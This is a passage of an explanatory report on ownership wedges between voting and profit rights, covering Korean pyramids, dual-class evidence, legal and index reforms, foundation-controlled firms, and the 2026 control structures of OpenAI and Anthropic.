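| Held directly | 40 | 10 | 1.22 |
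| Held through pyramids | 10 | 40 | 0.98 |

If the families took direct stakes in all 100 companies, no company's value would change. The companies in pyramids nevertheless have a q 0.24 lower than the others, a discount of about 20%. Their wedge is 25 points, so each point seems to lower q by about 0.01. The East Asian regression gives 0.0176 for the same comparison, with votes held constant.

### Weak companies in Korean pyramids

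Almeida and Wolfenzon's theory predicts this kind of sorting, because it holds that families use pyramids to finance doubtful companies with other shareholders' money. Almeida and colleagues tested the idea with regulators' records on 1,085 companies in 47 Korean family groups from 1998 to 2004.

Diversion would also make companies low in a pyramid less profitable, so the researchers had to work out whether the low profits or the low position came first. They found that a company's distance from the family was related to its profitability in the previous year but not in the current one. This held only for companies that the family did not use to control others, although diversion should affect both kinds. Low profits also predicted which companies would later move further from the family.

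The most convincing test uses companies that had just joined a group. Of 303 newcomers, 163 had accounts for the year before they joined, when the family could not yet have tunneled money out of them. The less profitable of these companies tended to enter lower in the pyramid. The result held without the 16 companies that had come from other groups, whose previous controllers might have taken money out of them.

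This is good evidence that families sort, but the sorting was much weaker than in the example. A newcomer whose profitability was one standard deviation lower entered 0.16 steps further from the family, which is 19% of a standard deviation in position. Sorting of roughly that strength would put 30 weak and 20 strong companies in the pyramids, instead of 40 and 10, and would shrink the difference in q from 0.24 to 0.08. But one year's profit is a noisy measure of quality, so the true sorting may have been stronger.

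In a 2008 draft, Almeida and colleagues also reported that a company's profitability before joining a group predicted its position in the group but not its wedge. Selection therefore explains the lower profitability of companies in pyramids better than it explains the lower value of companies with wide wedges. The Korean results also do not rule out tunneling after a company joins. In Almeida and Wolfenzon's model, the family puts weak companies in pyramids and then diverts more from them.

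Sorting can also hurt shareholders, because the company that pays for a weak newcomer has other owners who share the cost. Almeida and colleagues found that companies through which families controlled other firms traded at a discount to other listed companies in the same groups. In December 2003 the oil refiner SK Corporation had a market value of $2.9 billion, although its stakes in two listed affiliates were worth $4.4 billion, so investors were in effect valuing the rest of its equity at −$1.5 billion. SK had large debts, but even after adding these back, its own business was worth 68 cents per dollar of assets. An activist fund had built a 15% stake during 2003 and started threatening a takeover, and by December 2004 the business was worth 92 cents per dollar of assets. Almeida and colleagues suggest that investors expected the fund to block some of the family's further pyramid investments.

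### Controls, fixed effects and matching

The simplest remedy is to compare companies that are equally profitable. In the example with 100 companies, this would probably remove the discount. But if a controller is diverting money, low profits are part of the damage, and holding profits constant hides that part. If profits are left out, the sorting distorts the comparison again. Using profits from before the family took control avoids both problems, but such data are rare.

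Researchers also cannot control for everything that affects the choice. In a model by Larrain and Tapia, a founder and an outside investor bargain over who will run a company. A rich but less able investor sometimes wins control because he can finance a larger company, and he typically has a wide wedge. The company is worth less because he runs it badly, even though his stake is large enough to deter him from stealing. Adams and Ferreira's first survey raised another possibility, that founders with few good projects have little need for cheap capital and so lose less by adopting voting arrangements that deter investors.

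Selection can also make wedges look less harmful than they are. This will happen in a simple comparison if founders of the best companies can demand the widest wedges. Adams and Ferreira describe a study of nearly 6,000 American listings by Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues (2022), which found that founders kept more control when private capital was plentiful, apparently because they could bargain harder with investors. Dual-class companies controlled by founders grew from 3% of listings in 1994–2006 to 19% in 2017–2019.

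A regression with *firm fixed effects* compares each company only with itself in other years, which removes the influence of its permanent traits. Cronqvist and Nilsson used this method in their Swedish study. The harm from votes was no longer statistically significant once the regression included cash-flow rights. Adams and Ferreira report that the wedge itself had no significant effect either.

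Ownership hardly changes from year to year. Half of the yearly changes in a Korean company's position were between −0.02 and +0.04 steps. In East Asia, the standard deviation of the wedge across companies was about 7 points. If the standard deviation within a company over the years is only 1 point, an estimate from those changes is about seven times less precise, other things being equal. A standard error of 0.003 would become 0.021, about twice the East Asian estimate of 0.0103. Failing to find an effect this way is therefore weak evidence that none exists. Fixed effects also don't remove the bias that arises when a founder sells shares because he expects bad years ahead.

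Cremers and colleagues used matching to study American dual-class companies, but matching accounts only for characteristics that researchers can measure. Adams and Ferreira note that a founder still held a top position at listing in 52% of the dual-class companies in that study, compared with 40% of their matches. Especially strong investor demand may also have allowed some companies to obtain both a high price and dual-class shares.

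### Instruments

An *instrument* is something that predicts the wedge well (a strong *first stage*) and is connected to the company's value only through the wedge (the *exclusion restriction*). If researchers can find one, they can use only the differences in the wedge that it produces, almost as if those differences had been assigned by lottery.

Gompers and colleagues tried this with American dual-class companies from 1995 to 2002. The best predictor of dual-class shares was having a person's name in the company's name, followed by being in the media industry. Founders are presumably more attached to companies that carry their names, and owners of newspapers and broadcasters may enjoy the influence.

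Both instruments have problems. Gompers and colleagues found that being a media company was directly related to q, so they used it as a control variable instead. A person's name in the company's name often means that a founder or family is still involved, which may affect value regardless of the voting rules. Villalonga and Amit (2010) cite several studies in which family ownership or a founder as chief executive was associated with higher value.

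Even a small direct effect can badly bias the estimate. Suppose each point of wedge lowers q by 0.01, and companies named after a person have wedges 4 points wider. The wider wedge alone would lower their q by 0.04. If the founder's presence also raises q by 0.06, their q will instead be 0.02 higher, and the researcher will conclude that each point of wedge raises q by 0.005. With a weaker instrument that widens the wedge by only 1 point, the same founder effect produces an estimate of +0.05 per point, which is even further from the true effect of −0.01.

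The first stage was also weak. Researchers judge its strength by the F-statistic, which they usually want to be at least 10. Adams and Ferreira report an F-statistic below 10 for companies whose insiders had most of the votes but a minority of the profits, about 40% of the dual-class companies. The evidence was otherwise strongest in this group. Since the insiders' control was already secure, differences in company value should mainly reflect their share of the profits. Value rose significantly with that share in three of five regressions with instruments.

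When Gompers and colleagues used instruments in the wider sample, the effect of votes lost almost all its statistical significance, while the effect of cash-flow rights generally remained significant. *Extreme Governance* reports that the estimates stayed similar in size, so the effect of votes became less certain but did not disappear. The positive effect of cash-flow rights is the only result that held under all their methods.

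American banks provide a better instrument. Their trust departments held some of the bank's own shares for clients, who received the dividends while the bank could often cast the votes. In a 1966 congressional study, 210 of the 300 largest banks held an average of 8% of their own shares this way. Adams and Santos (2006), as summarized by Adams and Ferreira, used data from that study, and their instrument was the laws in some states that barred banks from voting these shares. They found that value and profitability rose with the votes managers controlled, up to a point.

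These votes gave managers no extra share of the profits, so they are close to a pure wedge, and the result counts against the view that extra votes always do harm. However, the banks controlled only about 4.6% of their own votes on average, and a little protection from shareholders may be useful to managers even if complete protection is harmful.

### Founding families

Families control most American dual-class companies, so a comparison with other companies may measure the effect of the family instead of the shares. *Control risk premium* (Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the family-risk study discussed earlier, examined who owns the low-vote shares and what they earn. According to Adams and Ferreira, the 2023 draft covered companies in the Russell 3000, a broad index of American shares, from 2001 to 2017. A founding family held the high-vote shares in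 89% of the dual-class companies.

Outside shareholders in these family companies earned about 2.5 percentage points a year more (3.5 in the 2018 version) than those in single-class companies without family control, after standard adjustments for risk. The few dual-class companies without family control had no such premium, while single-class family companies had a smaller one. Writing for ECGI, a corporate governance research network, David Reeb reports that the difference between dual-class and single-class family companies was not statistically significant. He concludes that investors are pricing family control rather than votes. Family companies also did 2.8 to 4.4 points worse during industry shocks, which fits the idea that the extra return is compensation for risk.

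This is a serious problem for studies that compare dual-class companies with all other companies. It is less of a problem for the European evidence. Bennedsen and Nielsen found their 23% discount by comparing family companies with one another, so family control alone cannot explain it.

High returns also don't show that a wedge is harmless, because investors who expect waste can pay less for the shares and still earn high returns even though the money is wasted. Adams and Ferreira note that the premium may instead reflect founders' skill, which is hard to separate from payment for risk.

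Reeb (2025) argues that sophisticated investors would avoid dual-class companies if outside shareholders were losing out. Anderson and colleagues found that such investors hold most of the low-vote shares, but some of them run index funds and have to buy whatever is in the index, which weakens this evidence. The 2018 version of *The Control Risk Premium* also found no evidence of higher pay or headquarters spending. Masulis and colleagues did find higher pay where insiders had more votes relative to their share of the profits, but they were mainly comparing dual-class companies with one another.

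### Is the harm established?

In 2008 Adams and Ferreira concluded that research had not established that separating voting rights from cash-flow rights destroys shareholder value. Most comparisons of company value had found a discount at companies with a wedge, they accepted, but the results often depended on how researchers measured the wedge. Very few remained significant when voting rights and cash-flow rights entered the regression separately. Studies of companies that changed their voting rules did not establish whether the wedge causes losses either, because companies tend to make such changes when they expect to benefit. Adams and Ferreira warned against regulation that assumed the harm.

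In 2026, Adams and Ferreira still called the link between dual-class shares and value "tenuous and uncertain", despite much better American data. They thought one reason might be that researchers kept treating the shares as a way to entrench founders and paid too little attention to founders' plans for the company.

Masulis and colleagues have the best empirical reply. They argue that no credible instruments for ownership exist, and that weak ones can give worse answers than an ordinary regression, as in the example with company names. Instead, they tested for specific behavior the theory predicts and found the higher pay, worse acquisitions, and less valuable cash and capital spending described earlier. They found the same patterns when they compared dual-class companies with similar single-class ones.

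A selection explanation has to account for all of these results. Perhaps bad managers are more likely to choose wide wedges, and would have wasted cash and made poor acquisitions anyway. The pay result is harder to explain this way, because a board that was free to act would have little reason to pay bad managers more. The results are therefore fairly strong evidence that controllers who own little of their companies cause losses. They are weaker evidence that voting power itself does, because Masulis and colleagues did not separate its effect from that of low ownership.

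The gap could cause losses to shareholders even if controlling owners steal nothing. Holmen and Högfeldt attribute the discounts on Swedish pyramids mainly to overinvestment, not tunneling.

In *Controllers Unbound*, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) expect the recent loosening of legal limits on controllers, including in Delaware, to give controllers substantial private benefits and to cost public investors more than controllers gain. This is a forecast based on controllers' incentives, so it doesn't resolve Adams and Ferreira's objections to the data.

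How much these objections matter depends on what the wedge is used for. A regulator considering a ban on dual-class shares needs to know whether companies would be worth more without them, and the evidence on that is poor. An investor deciding what to pay for a share can use the wedge as a warning sign even if it only identifies companies that were already weak.

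## Laws, listing rules and index rules that limited the gap

A change in the law can help with endogeneity, because it alters many companies' ownership at once for reasons that have little to do with any one company's prospects. If lawmakers ban a device and the companies that used it gain value relative to similar companies, the device was probably harmful.

Controllers often respond to a reform by switching to another device, so the wedge survives and the reform provides little evidence about the wedge's effects. Many reforms also apply to every company in a country, which leaves no unaffected companies for comparison. Investors often anticipate reforms, so share prices reflect part of the expected gain before a law passes. If shareholders stand to gain 5% from a law and already think it 60% likely to pass, its passage will raise share prices by only 2%.

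### The end of American pyramids

In the 1930s the United States had more than 50 large pyramidal groups, which included about half of its largest manufacturers. Most of these groups were gone by 1950. *The Great Pyramids of America* (Kandel, Kosenko and colleagues, 2013) uses hand-collected records to work out why.

The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 targeted pyramids most directly. Court challenges delayed its enforcement until about 1940, but the few utility pyramids that survived to 1950 had only two tiers. Only about a fifth of the groups were mainly in utilities, so this law cannot explain what happened to the rest.

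From 1935 Congress also taxed dividends between companies. The tax applied each time money moved up a level, so it cost tall pyramids the most. At an effective rate of 6%, for example, a dollar that passes up through five levels arrives as 73 cents. A parent could avoid the tax by owning more than 85% of its subsidiary. Under the Investment Company Act of 1940, holding companies that owned less than half of the companies they controlled also risked regulation as investment funds.

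The table shows how these thresholds affect the wedge by giving the controller's share of the bottom company's profits if the stake is the same at every level.

| Stake at each level | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, often enough for control | 4% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 50%, the Investment Company Act threshold | 25% | 12.5% | 6% |
| 85%, the dividend tax threshold | 72% | 61% | 52% |

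Controllers responded much as one would expect. Pyramids became flatter, and companies raised their stakes in their subsidiaries during the 1940s, often above 85%. Dividends between companies also shrank as a fraction of all dividends. (The tax did not touch a family's own stake in the top company, so a gap could remain there.)

The role of the other reforms is less certain. After the Investment Company Act of 1940, most stakes between companies exceeded 50%, but none of the groups in the study appeared on the lists of regulated funds or in court cases under the Act. The securities laws of 1933 and 1934 outlawed several common forms of tunneling. Family-controlled groups then disappeared faster than groups whose top company was widely held, which makes sense if families valued their pyramids mainly for private benefits. Kandel and colleagues found no evidence that estate taxes or antitrust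 cases played a direct part. They conclude that it took many measures and years of political hostility to big business to produce an economy of freestanding companies.

The dividend tax is the law most likely to have narrowed wedges, since controllers had few other reasons to raise their stakes above 85%. It is much harder to tell whether the other shareholders gained, because the changes happened during a depression and a world war.

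Britain instead discouraged pyramids with a 1968 takeover rule, which requires anyone bidding for 30% or more of a listed company to bid for all of it. A group that controls a company with a 25% stake can therefore no longer fight off a rival by buying a few more shares. Kandel and colleagues cite this rule as a reason British pyramids are unstable.

### Banning one device at a time

Between the world wars, companies with multiple-vote shares represented more than half of Belgium's corporate capital, according to Willems's *Multiple Voting Right (MV) in the General Meeting of shareholders in Belgium*. Banks and holding companies used the shares to control businesses in which they had invested little. Parliament debated several bills without passing one, and in 1934 the government abolished the shares by royal decree.

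Wedges remained common in Belgium after the ban because controllers could still use the pyramids and voting agreements described earlier. Controllers may have turned to these methods because of the ban, but Belgian holding companies were already powerful before 1934, so it is hard to say how much the ban contributed.

An Israeli law of December 2013 limits pyramids to two layers of companies with publicly held securities, and it gave existing groups up to six years to comply. If a family controls a three-level pyramid with a 50% stake at each level, buying out the middle company's public shareholders removes that layer from the count and raises the family's share of the bottom company's profits from 12.5% to 25%. But the group could also meet the limit by replacing those shareholders with private partners, which would leave the wedge unchanged. Even with only two layers, a family that can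 keep control with 30% at each level receives just 9% of the bottom company's profits.

Since 2014, South Korea has barred its largest business groups from creating new circular holdings, in which company A owns part of B, B owns part of C, and C owns part of A. Groups could keep their existing circular holdings. The government also encouraged groups to reorganize under holding companies, which must own at least 20% of each listed subsidiary, or 30% for those added since the end of 2021. This makes a group much easier to understand, but a group whose holding company has 30% stakes is still a pyramid.

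Korea's more recent reforms mostly leave ownership unchanged and are meant to make diversion harder. In 2025 it amended its Commercial Act so that directors owe a duty to shareholders as well as to the company. It also required large listed companies to allow cumulative voting, which lets shareholders put all their votes behind one candidate. In an election for seven directors, holders of just over an eighth of the votes can be sure of choosing one. In 2026 Korea required companies to cancel most of the shares they buy back. Controllers had sometimes placed such shares with friendly holders.

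In the standard diversion model, stronger legal protection reduces diversion most where the controller has a small share of the profits. Companies with wide wedges should therefore gain the most from it, and a good test would compare them with other Korean companies. The rise in the Korean market as a whole, about three-quarters in 2025, is a poor guide because a boom in memory chips could account for much of it.

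### When American exchanges had different rules

The United States is a better comparison because its exchanges had different policies on dual-class shares in the 1980s. Lel, Netter and colleagues (2025), in *Dual‐Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, studied how share prices reacted as those policies changed. The New York Stock Exchange was moving away from its old rule against unequal votes, while the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), which ran Nasdaq, was moving towards such a rule. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its own restriction, Rule 19c-4, in July 1988, and a federal appeals court struck it down in June 1990.

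*Dual-Class Shares and Firm Valuation*, the working-paper version by Lel, Netter and colleagues (2022), covers 13 such events. It measures each company's risk-adjusted return over three days. It includes companies that had no plans to change their shares, which avoids the usual problem of studying only companies that chose dual-class shares.

Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange lost a total of 0.8% over three events that made dual-class shares more likely there. On Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange, the share-price reaction to ten events favored one share, one vote by a total of 3.9%. Investors seemed less keen on banning dual-class shares at companies that did a lot of research or had large institutional shareholders. The reaction was close to zero for companies in their first year after listing.

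Only five of the 13 reactions were statistically significant. Three were to NASD decisions and account for about 2.7 of the 3.9 points. The other two were in New York. The SEC's proposal and adoption of its rule barely moved prices, perhaps because investors already expected them.

The long-run results point the other way. Lel and colleagues matched companies on Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange with New York Stock Exchange companies in the same industry that had similar market values and growth prospects, then compared 1984–1990 with 1981–1983. Relative to the New York companies, research spending fell by about an eighth, profitability by 3.3 percentage points and the ratio of market to book value by 0.184. The working paper presents these declines as the effect of a ban, whereas the published article's abstract argues that a blanket ban would reduce research, value and profitability.

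Both sets of results could be right if investors welcomed a policy that later hurt them. It seems more likely that the long-run comparison reflects something other than a ban, since there was no ban for most of those seven years. The SEC's rule lasted less than two years and restricted companies that took votes away from existing shareholders. New companies could still list with two classes. In the middle of the decade, companies on Nasdaq and the American Stock Exchange were the ones free to adopt dual-class shares, as in Kim and colleagues' comparison.

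The long-run effect is also too big. Only 4.7% of the companies in the study already had dual-class shares. If another 10% would have adopted them when allowed, the market-to-book ratio of each of these companies would have to fall by 1.84 to lower the average by 0.184. But the average ratio was only about 1.72.

The short-run gain has a milder version of the same problem. If only a tenth of companies would have adopted dual-class shares without a ban, a 3.9% average gain means a gain of 39% for each of them. Lel and colleagues found a larger reaction among the 5% of companies most likely to adopt (0.17% a day) than among the others (0.11%), but a ban should have affected the others even less than that. Part of the gain may come from the risk adjustment, which used each company's sensitivity to the market from before the first event, up to seven years earlier.

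The share price reactions are still reasonable evidence that investors disliked letting established companies reduce their shareholders' votes. They are weaker evidence about founders who list with two classes from the start, because the public can then pay less for the low-vote shares. The exchanges later adopted restrictions similar to the SEC's, which still treat the two cases differently.

### Index rules

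An index provider can discourage unequal voting without a change in the law, because funds that track its index have no reason to buy a company it leaves out. In March 2017 the social media company Snap sold shares with no votes to the public. That July, S&P Dow Jones Indices barred companies with more than one class of share from joining the S&P 500 and its indices of smaller American companies, though existing members could stay. It dropped the exclusion in April 2023.

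Dual-class shares stayed common among new listings despite the exclusion, probably because the penalty was too small to deter founders. If exclusion lowers the share price by 3%, a founder with 20% of a $10 billion company loses $60 million on paper, and many founders would accept that loss to keep control.

The exclusion also made the indices less representative. Kim and colleagues found that dual-class companies' share of American stock market value grew from about 2% in the early 1980s to over 9% in 2013–2022.

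In 2017, FTSE Russell, another large index provider, chose a milder rule that required public shareholders to have more than 5% of a company's votes. The table applies this minimum to companies whose founder has ten-vote shares and whose public shareholders have one-vote shares.

| Founder's profits | Founder's votes | Wedge (points) | Public's votes | Meets the minimum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 26 | 4% | No |
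| 50% | 91% | 41 | 9% | Yes |
| 20% | 71% | 51 | 29% | Yes |
| 10% | 53% | 43 | 47% | Yes |

The rule excludes only the founder with the narrowest wedge and the largest share of the profits, while admitting founders with wider wedges. It does, however, keep out companies like Snap.

Price changes after index decisions are also hard to interpret. When a company joins an index, funds that track the index have to buy its shares, which may raise the price even if the company is poorly governed. A price rise after S&P's 2023 reversal would therefore not show that investors had stopped worrying about the wedge.

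Index providers also had to decide how quickly to admit the very large companies that listed in 2026. Chief Investment Officer's *Closing the Representation Gap*, an opinion article from November 2026, recommends early entry only for companies that are large relative to existing members. More than 80% of new listings are worth less than $2 billion, so admitting all of them early would force funds to make many trades for little benefit.

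The article also notes that an index can keep a very large company's initial weight small by counting only the shares available to the public. SpaceX raised about $85 billion at a valuation of $1.77 trillion by selling only around 5% of its shares. An index that counted just those shares would at first weight it as an $85 billion company. This limits how much index funds have to buy, but it gives them no more say in how Musk runs the company.

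### Looser rules in Europe

Many governments and exchanges were relaxing their rules while some investors were pressing for tighter ones. Hong Kong, Singapore and London decided to admit dual-class companies, which Lel and colleagues attribute to competition for listings. The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, reports that 60% of the jurisdictions it covers now allow multiple-vote shares.

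In July 2024 London made it easier for companies with dual-class shares to join its main listing category and stopped requiring a shareholder vote on large deals between a company and its controlling shareholder. The second change may matter more for tunneling, since Liu and Magnan found that rules requiring approval of self-dealing were associated with higher company value.

The European Union's directive on multiple-vote shares, part of its 2024 Listing Act, covers only companies first seeking to list on a multilateral trading facility, a type of market used largely by smaller companies. Member states must let these companies have multiple-vote shares but may still restrict the shares elsewhere, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Listing Act directive on multiple vote share structures* explains. Creating the shares requires a qualified majority of shareholders. Member states must also either cap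 the number of votes per share or stop the extra votes from deciding certain major resolutions by themselves. Hopt and Kalss, in *Multiple Voting Shares in Europe*, call the directive a step in the right direction but would have preferred it to cover all listed companies.

Member states had until December 5, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany had already gone further in 2023, when it allowed up to ten votes per share in any stock corporation. However, Kinstellar's *Multiple Voting Rights* notes that every shareholder has to agree, so a company that is already listed can almost never use the German law. Belgium's cabinet approved a draft law in July 2026. Lexgo's *Multiple voting shares in Belgian listed companies* describes a Belgian working group's proposal to allow up to 20 votes per share and let listed companies adopt such shares with safeguards.

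The main argument for loosening the rules is that a ban may keep companies from going public. A founder who insists on a majority of the votes can sell just under half of a company with one class of share, but can sell 90% with ten-vote shares. Adams and Ferreira warn that founders who cannot separate votes from profits may raise less money from the public. Studies of listed companies do not capture this effect, because companies that stay private are not in the data.

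Companies don't always give some shares more votes than others, even when the law allows it. Since 2019, Belgium has let listed companies give double votes to shares held for more than two years, but Vos and Monnens (2025) count only 14 that have done so. *Reassessing Multiple Vote Share Structures in EU Capital Markets* reports that dual-class listings declined markedly in the Nordic countries over the ten years to 2024, particularly in Sweden, where dual-class shares had long been common.

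Braggion and Giannetti found that dual-class shares went from very popular in Britain in 1955 to rare by 1970 without regulatory intervention, apparently because investors turned against them. If Parliament had banned them in 1960, a before-and-after comparison would probably have made the decline look like an effect of the ban.

A French law of 2014, the Loi Florange, made double votes the default for shares held for at least two years and let a company's shareholders vote to opt out. Becht, in *Loyalty Shares with Tenure Voting*, found that companies mostly kept the voting rules they had before, except where the French state owned a stake. The proportion of newly listed companies with double votes rose from about 40% to 50%. Companies that kept their old rules had a significantly higher ratio of market to book value than companies forced to change. The unwanted double votes may have done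 harm, or investors may have disliked owning a company alongside a government that could impose its wishes on them.

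## Controllers that cannot keep the profits

Some people control companies without being allowed to profit from them. The trustees of a charitable foundation, the officials who supervise a state-owned company and the managers of an index fund decide how shares are voted, but the dividends go to a charity, the treasury or the fund's investors. If wedges do harm only because controllers take money for themselves, these controllers should do no harm.

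A small change to the standard diversion model covers such cases. Suppose a diverted dollar is worth λ dollars to the controller, before the costs of diverting it. A controller entitled to a fraction α of the profits then diverts

s = (λ − α) / k

or nothing if λ is below α. For a family that can pocket the money, λ is 1 and the formula is the original one. Trustees who have no share of the profits and can't pocket anything take nothing. But if they value a dollar spent on a favorite cause at 40 cents, they divert 10% of the profits to it when k is 4.

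The model of bad projects is much more pessimistic. In it, a controller with no share of the profits will accept any loss in exchange for a small private benefit, such as prestige, a quiet life or the gratitude of voters. This controller also has no financial reason to work hard.

### Industrial foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit that holds a controlling stake in a business. Eldar and Orberg give Novo Nordisk, Ikea, Carlsberg and Rolex as examples of companies controlled this way. Foundations control about 1,000 companies in Denmark, which account for 12% of national turnover and nearly a quarter of exports, according to PhiLab's *Danish Industrial Foundations*.

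In 2016 the Novo Nordisk Foundation owned 24.9% of Novo Nordisk's shares and had 75.1% of the votes, Medical Xpress (2016) reported. That is a wedge of about 50 percentage points, or a ratio of votes to shares of about three to one. But the 24.9% overstates the financial incentive that the people who run the foundation have to raise profits, because they can't keep the dividends, which pay for research grants and other causes.

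Foundation-owned companies nevertheless seem to do reasonably well. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023) reviews research from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, and concludes that foundation ownership is financially sustainable where governance is good. Steen Thomsen and co-authors found in 2018 that Danish foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. These differences could reflect patience, but they could also reflect a preference for avoiding difficult decisions, since a company with little debt can survive mediocre profits for a long time. The companies that founders leave to foundations also tend to be successful already, which makes foundation ownership look better in the comparison.

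Differences among foundations may be more informative. In a 2013 working paper, Henry Hansmann and Thomsen studied 113 Danish foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008. Companies were more profitable when they had more "managerial distance" between the foundation's board and the company's managers, for example because different people sat on the foundation's and the company's boards. Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that distance leads the foundation's board to judge the company as an outside investor would, and if they are right, capture by insiders is a bigger danger than theft.

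Foundations can also intervene forcefully. In October 2025 the Novo Nordisk Foundation disagreed with the company's board about how many directors to replace. The board's chair and six other independent directors left, and the foundation's own chair, a former chief executive of Novo Nordisk, took over as chair. This hardly seems like low effort, though it also reduced the separation between the foundation and the company.

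The Hershey Trust, which funds a school for children from poor families, is a rare case in which researchers have estimated what a nonprofit's control can cost shareholders. In 2002 the trustees, who had about 77% of the chocolate company's votes and less than a third of its equity, announced a plan to sell it. Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff (2008) estimate that the announcement raised the share price by more than 25%. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to stop the sale because he thought it would hurt the local community. When the trustees gave up, the price fell by nearly 12%. Although nobody had taken any money, Klick and Sitkoff estimate that shareholders lost $2.7 billion.

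### Companies, banks and governments

Claessens and colleagues found no significant wedge discount in East Asia for firms controlled by widely held companies and financial institutions. They suggest that managers may have fewer ways to divert benefits to themselves under such owners than under families or the state. This fits the view that private consumption causes the discount.

However, only 282 of the 1,301 companies had controllers of this kind. The full-sample estimate was a little over three times its standard error. With 282 otherwise similar companies, the standard error would be about twice as large, so an effect of the same size would probably not have been significant either. The result is therefore compatible with no harm and with as much harm as in the average company.

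State-controlled companies did have some discount, although officials can't legally keep the profits either. Corruption or political aims could explain it. For political reasons, a government might keep a loss-making factory open before an election or hold down prices to please voters.

Companies often improve when governments sell them. William Megginson, Robert Nash and Matthias van Randenborgh (1994) studied 61 companies in 18 countries before and after full or partial privatization, and found that profitability, output and investment rose. Employment did not fall, so overstaffing was probably not the main problem under state control. But governments choose which companies to sell and when, and they often open an industry to competition at about the same time, so better incentives may explain only part of the gain.

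### Index funds

The managers of an index fund usually vote its shares on behalf of the fund's investors. Lucian Bebchuk and Scott Hirst calculated in 2019 that the three largest managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 25% of the votes at companies in the S&P 500. None of them controls a typical large company alone, but together they can often decide a close vote.

Fund managers gain very little from using these votes well. Suppose a fund has $10 billion invested in one company and charges investors 0.1% a year. If better oversight raises the company's value by 1%, the investors gain $100 million and the manager gets an extra $100,000 a year in fees. The manager therefore has little reason to spend $2 million on that oversight, even though the investors would gain far more than that. Rival funds that track the same index would also get the same gain without paying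 for it.

Bebchuk and Hirst found that the three managers spent less than 0.2% of their fee income overseeing companies. They argue that index fund managers also defer too much to corporate executives, partly because they want to sell services such as retirement plans to the executives' companies. If so, the harm comes from the managers' low effort and their deference to executives.

The evidence on how index funds affect companies is mixed. Ian Appel, Todd Gormley and Donald Keim (2016) found that more ownership by passive funds led to more independent directors and fewer takeover defenses. Cornelius Schmidt and Rüdiger Fahlenbrach (2017) found that it led to more powerful chief executives and worse acquisitions. Both studies' results come from companies near the boundary between two Russell indices, where small differences in size can greatly change how much index funds own.

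### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. OpenAI announced that the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, would hold about 26% of the equity, plus a warrant for more shares if the company's value rose enough. Microsoft had about 27%, and employees and other investors had the rest.

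Gioino (2026) reports in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that the Foundation appoints every director and that its Safety and Security Committee can veto safety-related decisions. The Foundation therefore has full control over appointments but receives only about 26% of the profits, a wedge of roughly 74 points. Its stake still gives it some reason to care about money, because each dollar of profit that the company gives up for safety costs the Foundation about 26 cents that it could have spent on its charitable work.

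Investors cannot remove the Foundation. Its role also rests on commitments to the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee the nonprofit. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Gioino that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to sell shares to the public, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

Fried also said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had selected the current board. The Foundation's directors are supposed to check the company, but nearly all of them also sit on its board, so OpenAI has almost none of the managerial distance that was associated with higher profits in Denmark.

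### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, divides control between a trust and its founders. The company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before it sold shares to the public, describes five classes of stock, three of which have no claim on profits.

| Holder | Claim on profits | General shareholder votes | Directors chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
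| Long-Term Benefit Trust (one Class T share) | None | None | Four of seven |
| Seven co-founders (one Class F share, plus ordinary Class A shares) | About 10%, all from Class A | 50.1% from Class F, plus their Class A votes | Three of seven |
| Other Class A holders, including the public | Most of the rest | What remains of the 49.9% that Class A carries | None without the founders |
| Amazon and Google (Class N) | 28% | None, except where the law requires | None |
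| Other employees (Class E) | None from these shares | Certain limited matters | None |

The founders' 10% is an estimate. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares and that 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company. The figures for Amazon and Google come from *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which used the final prospectus.

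The founders have 50.1% of the vote and about 10% of the profits, a difference of about 40 points and a ratio of five to one. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the profits and the same vote. The difference would rise only to 48 points, but the ratio would rise to 25 to one. People who are giving away most of their wealth seem unlikely to become more dangerous to other shareholders, although the usual reasoning predicts that they would. They may still care about other things more than profits.

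The usual measures would miss the trust because it has no general votes and no share of the profits. It can still choose most of the board, although Zinner notes that one of its four seats requires additional approval. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing gives the trust no authority over daily management or strategy. The trust mainly chooses directors and gives advice. Its trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors.

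Anthropic's founders can lose control more easily than an ordinary controlling family can. Unless most of them agree on how to use the Class F share, its votes generally follow those of the Class A shareholders. The share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that the board then splits into three groups with staggered three-year terms, so outside shareholders would still need time to replace the directors they elect.

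The trust's share does not expire, but it has been less clear who can take away the trust's power. The pseudonymous writer loops, in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), found nothing in the company's charter before the public offering that let shareholders override the trust without its consent. Any such power had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. After reading the October filing, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

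Investors accepted these terms, buying about $81 billion of shares at $83 each in the November 2026 public offering. The shares closed at $88.91 on November 20. Nobody knows what investors would have paid for the same company under one share, one vote, so their purchases don't show that they consider the structure harmless.

### Too little or too much

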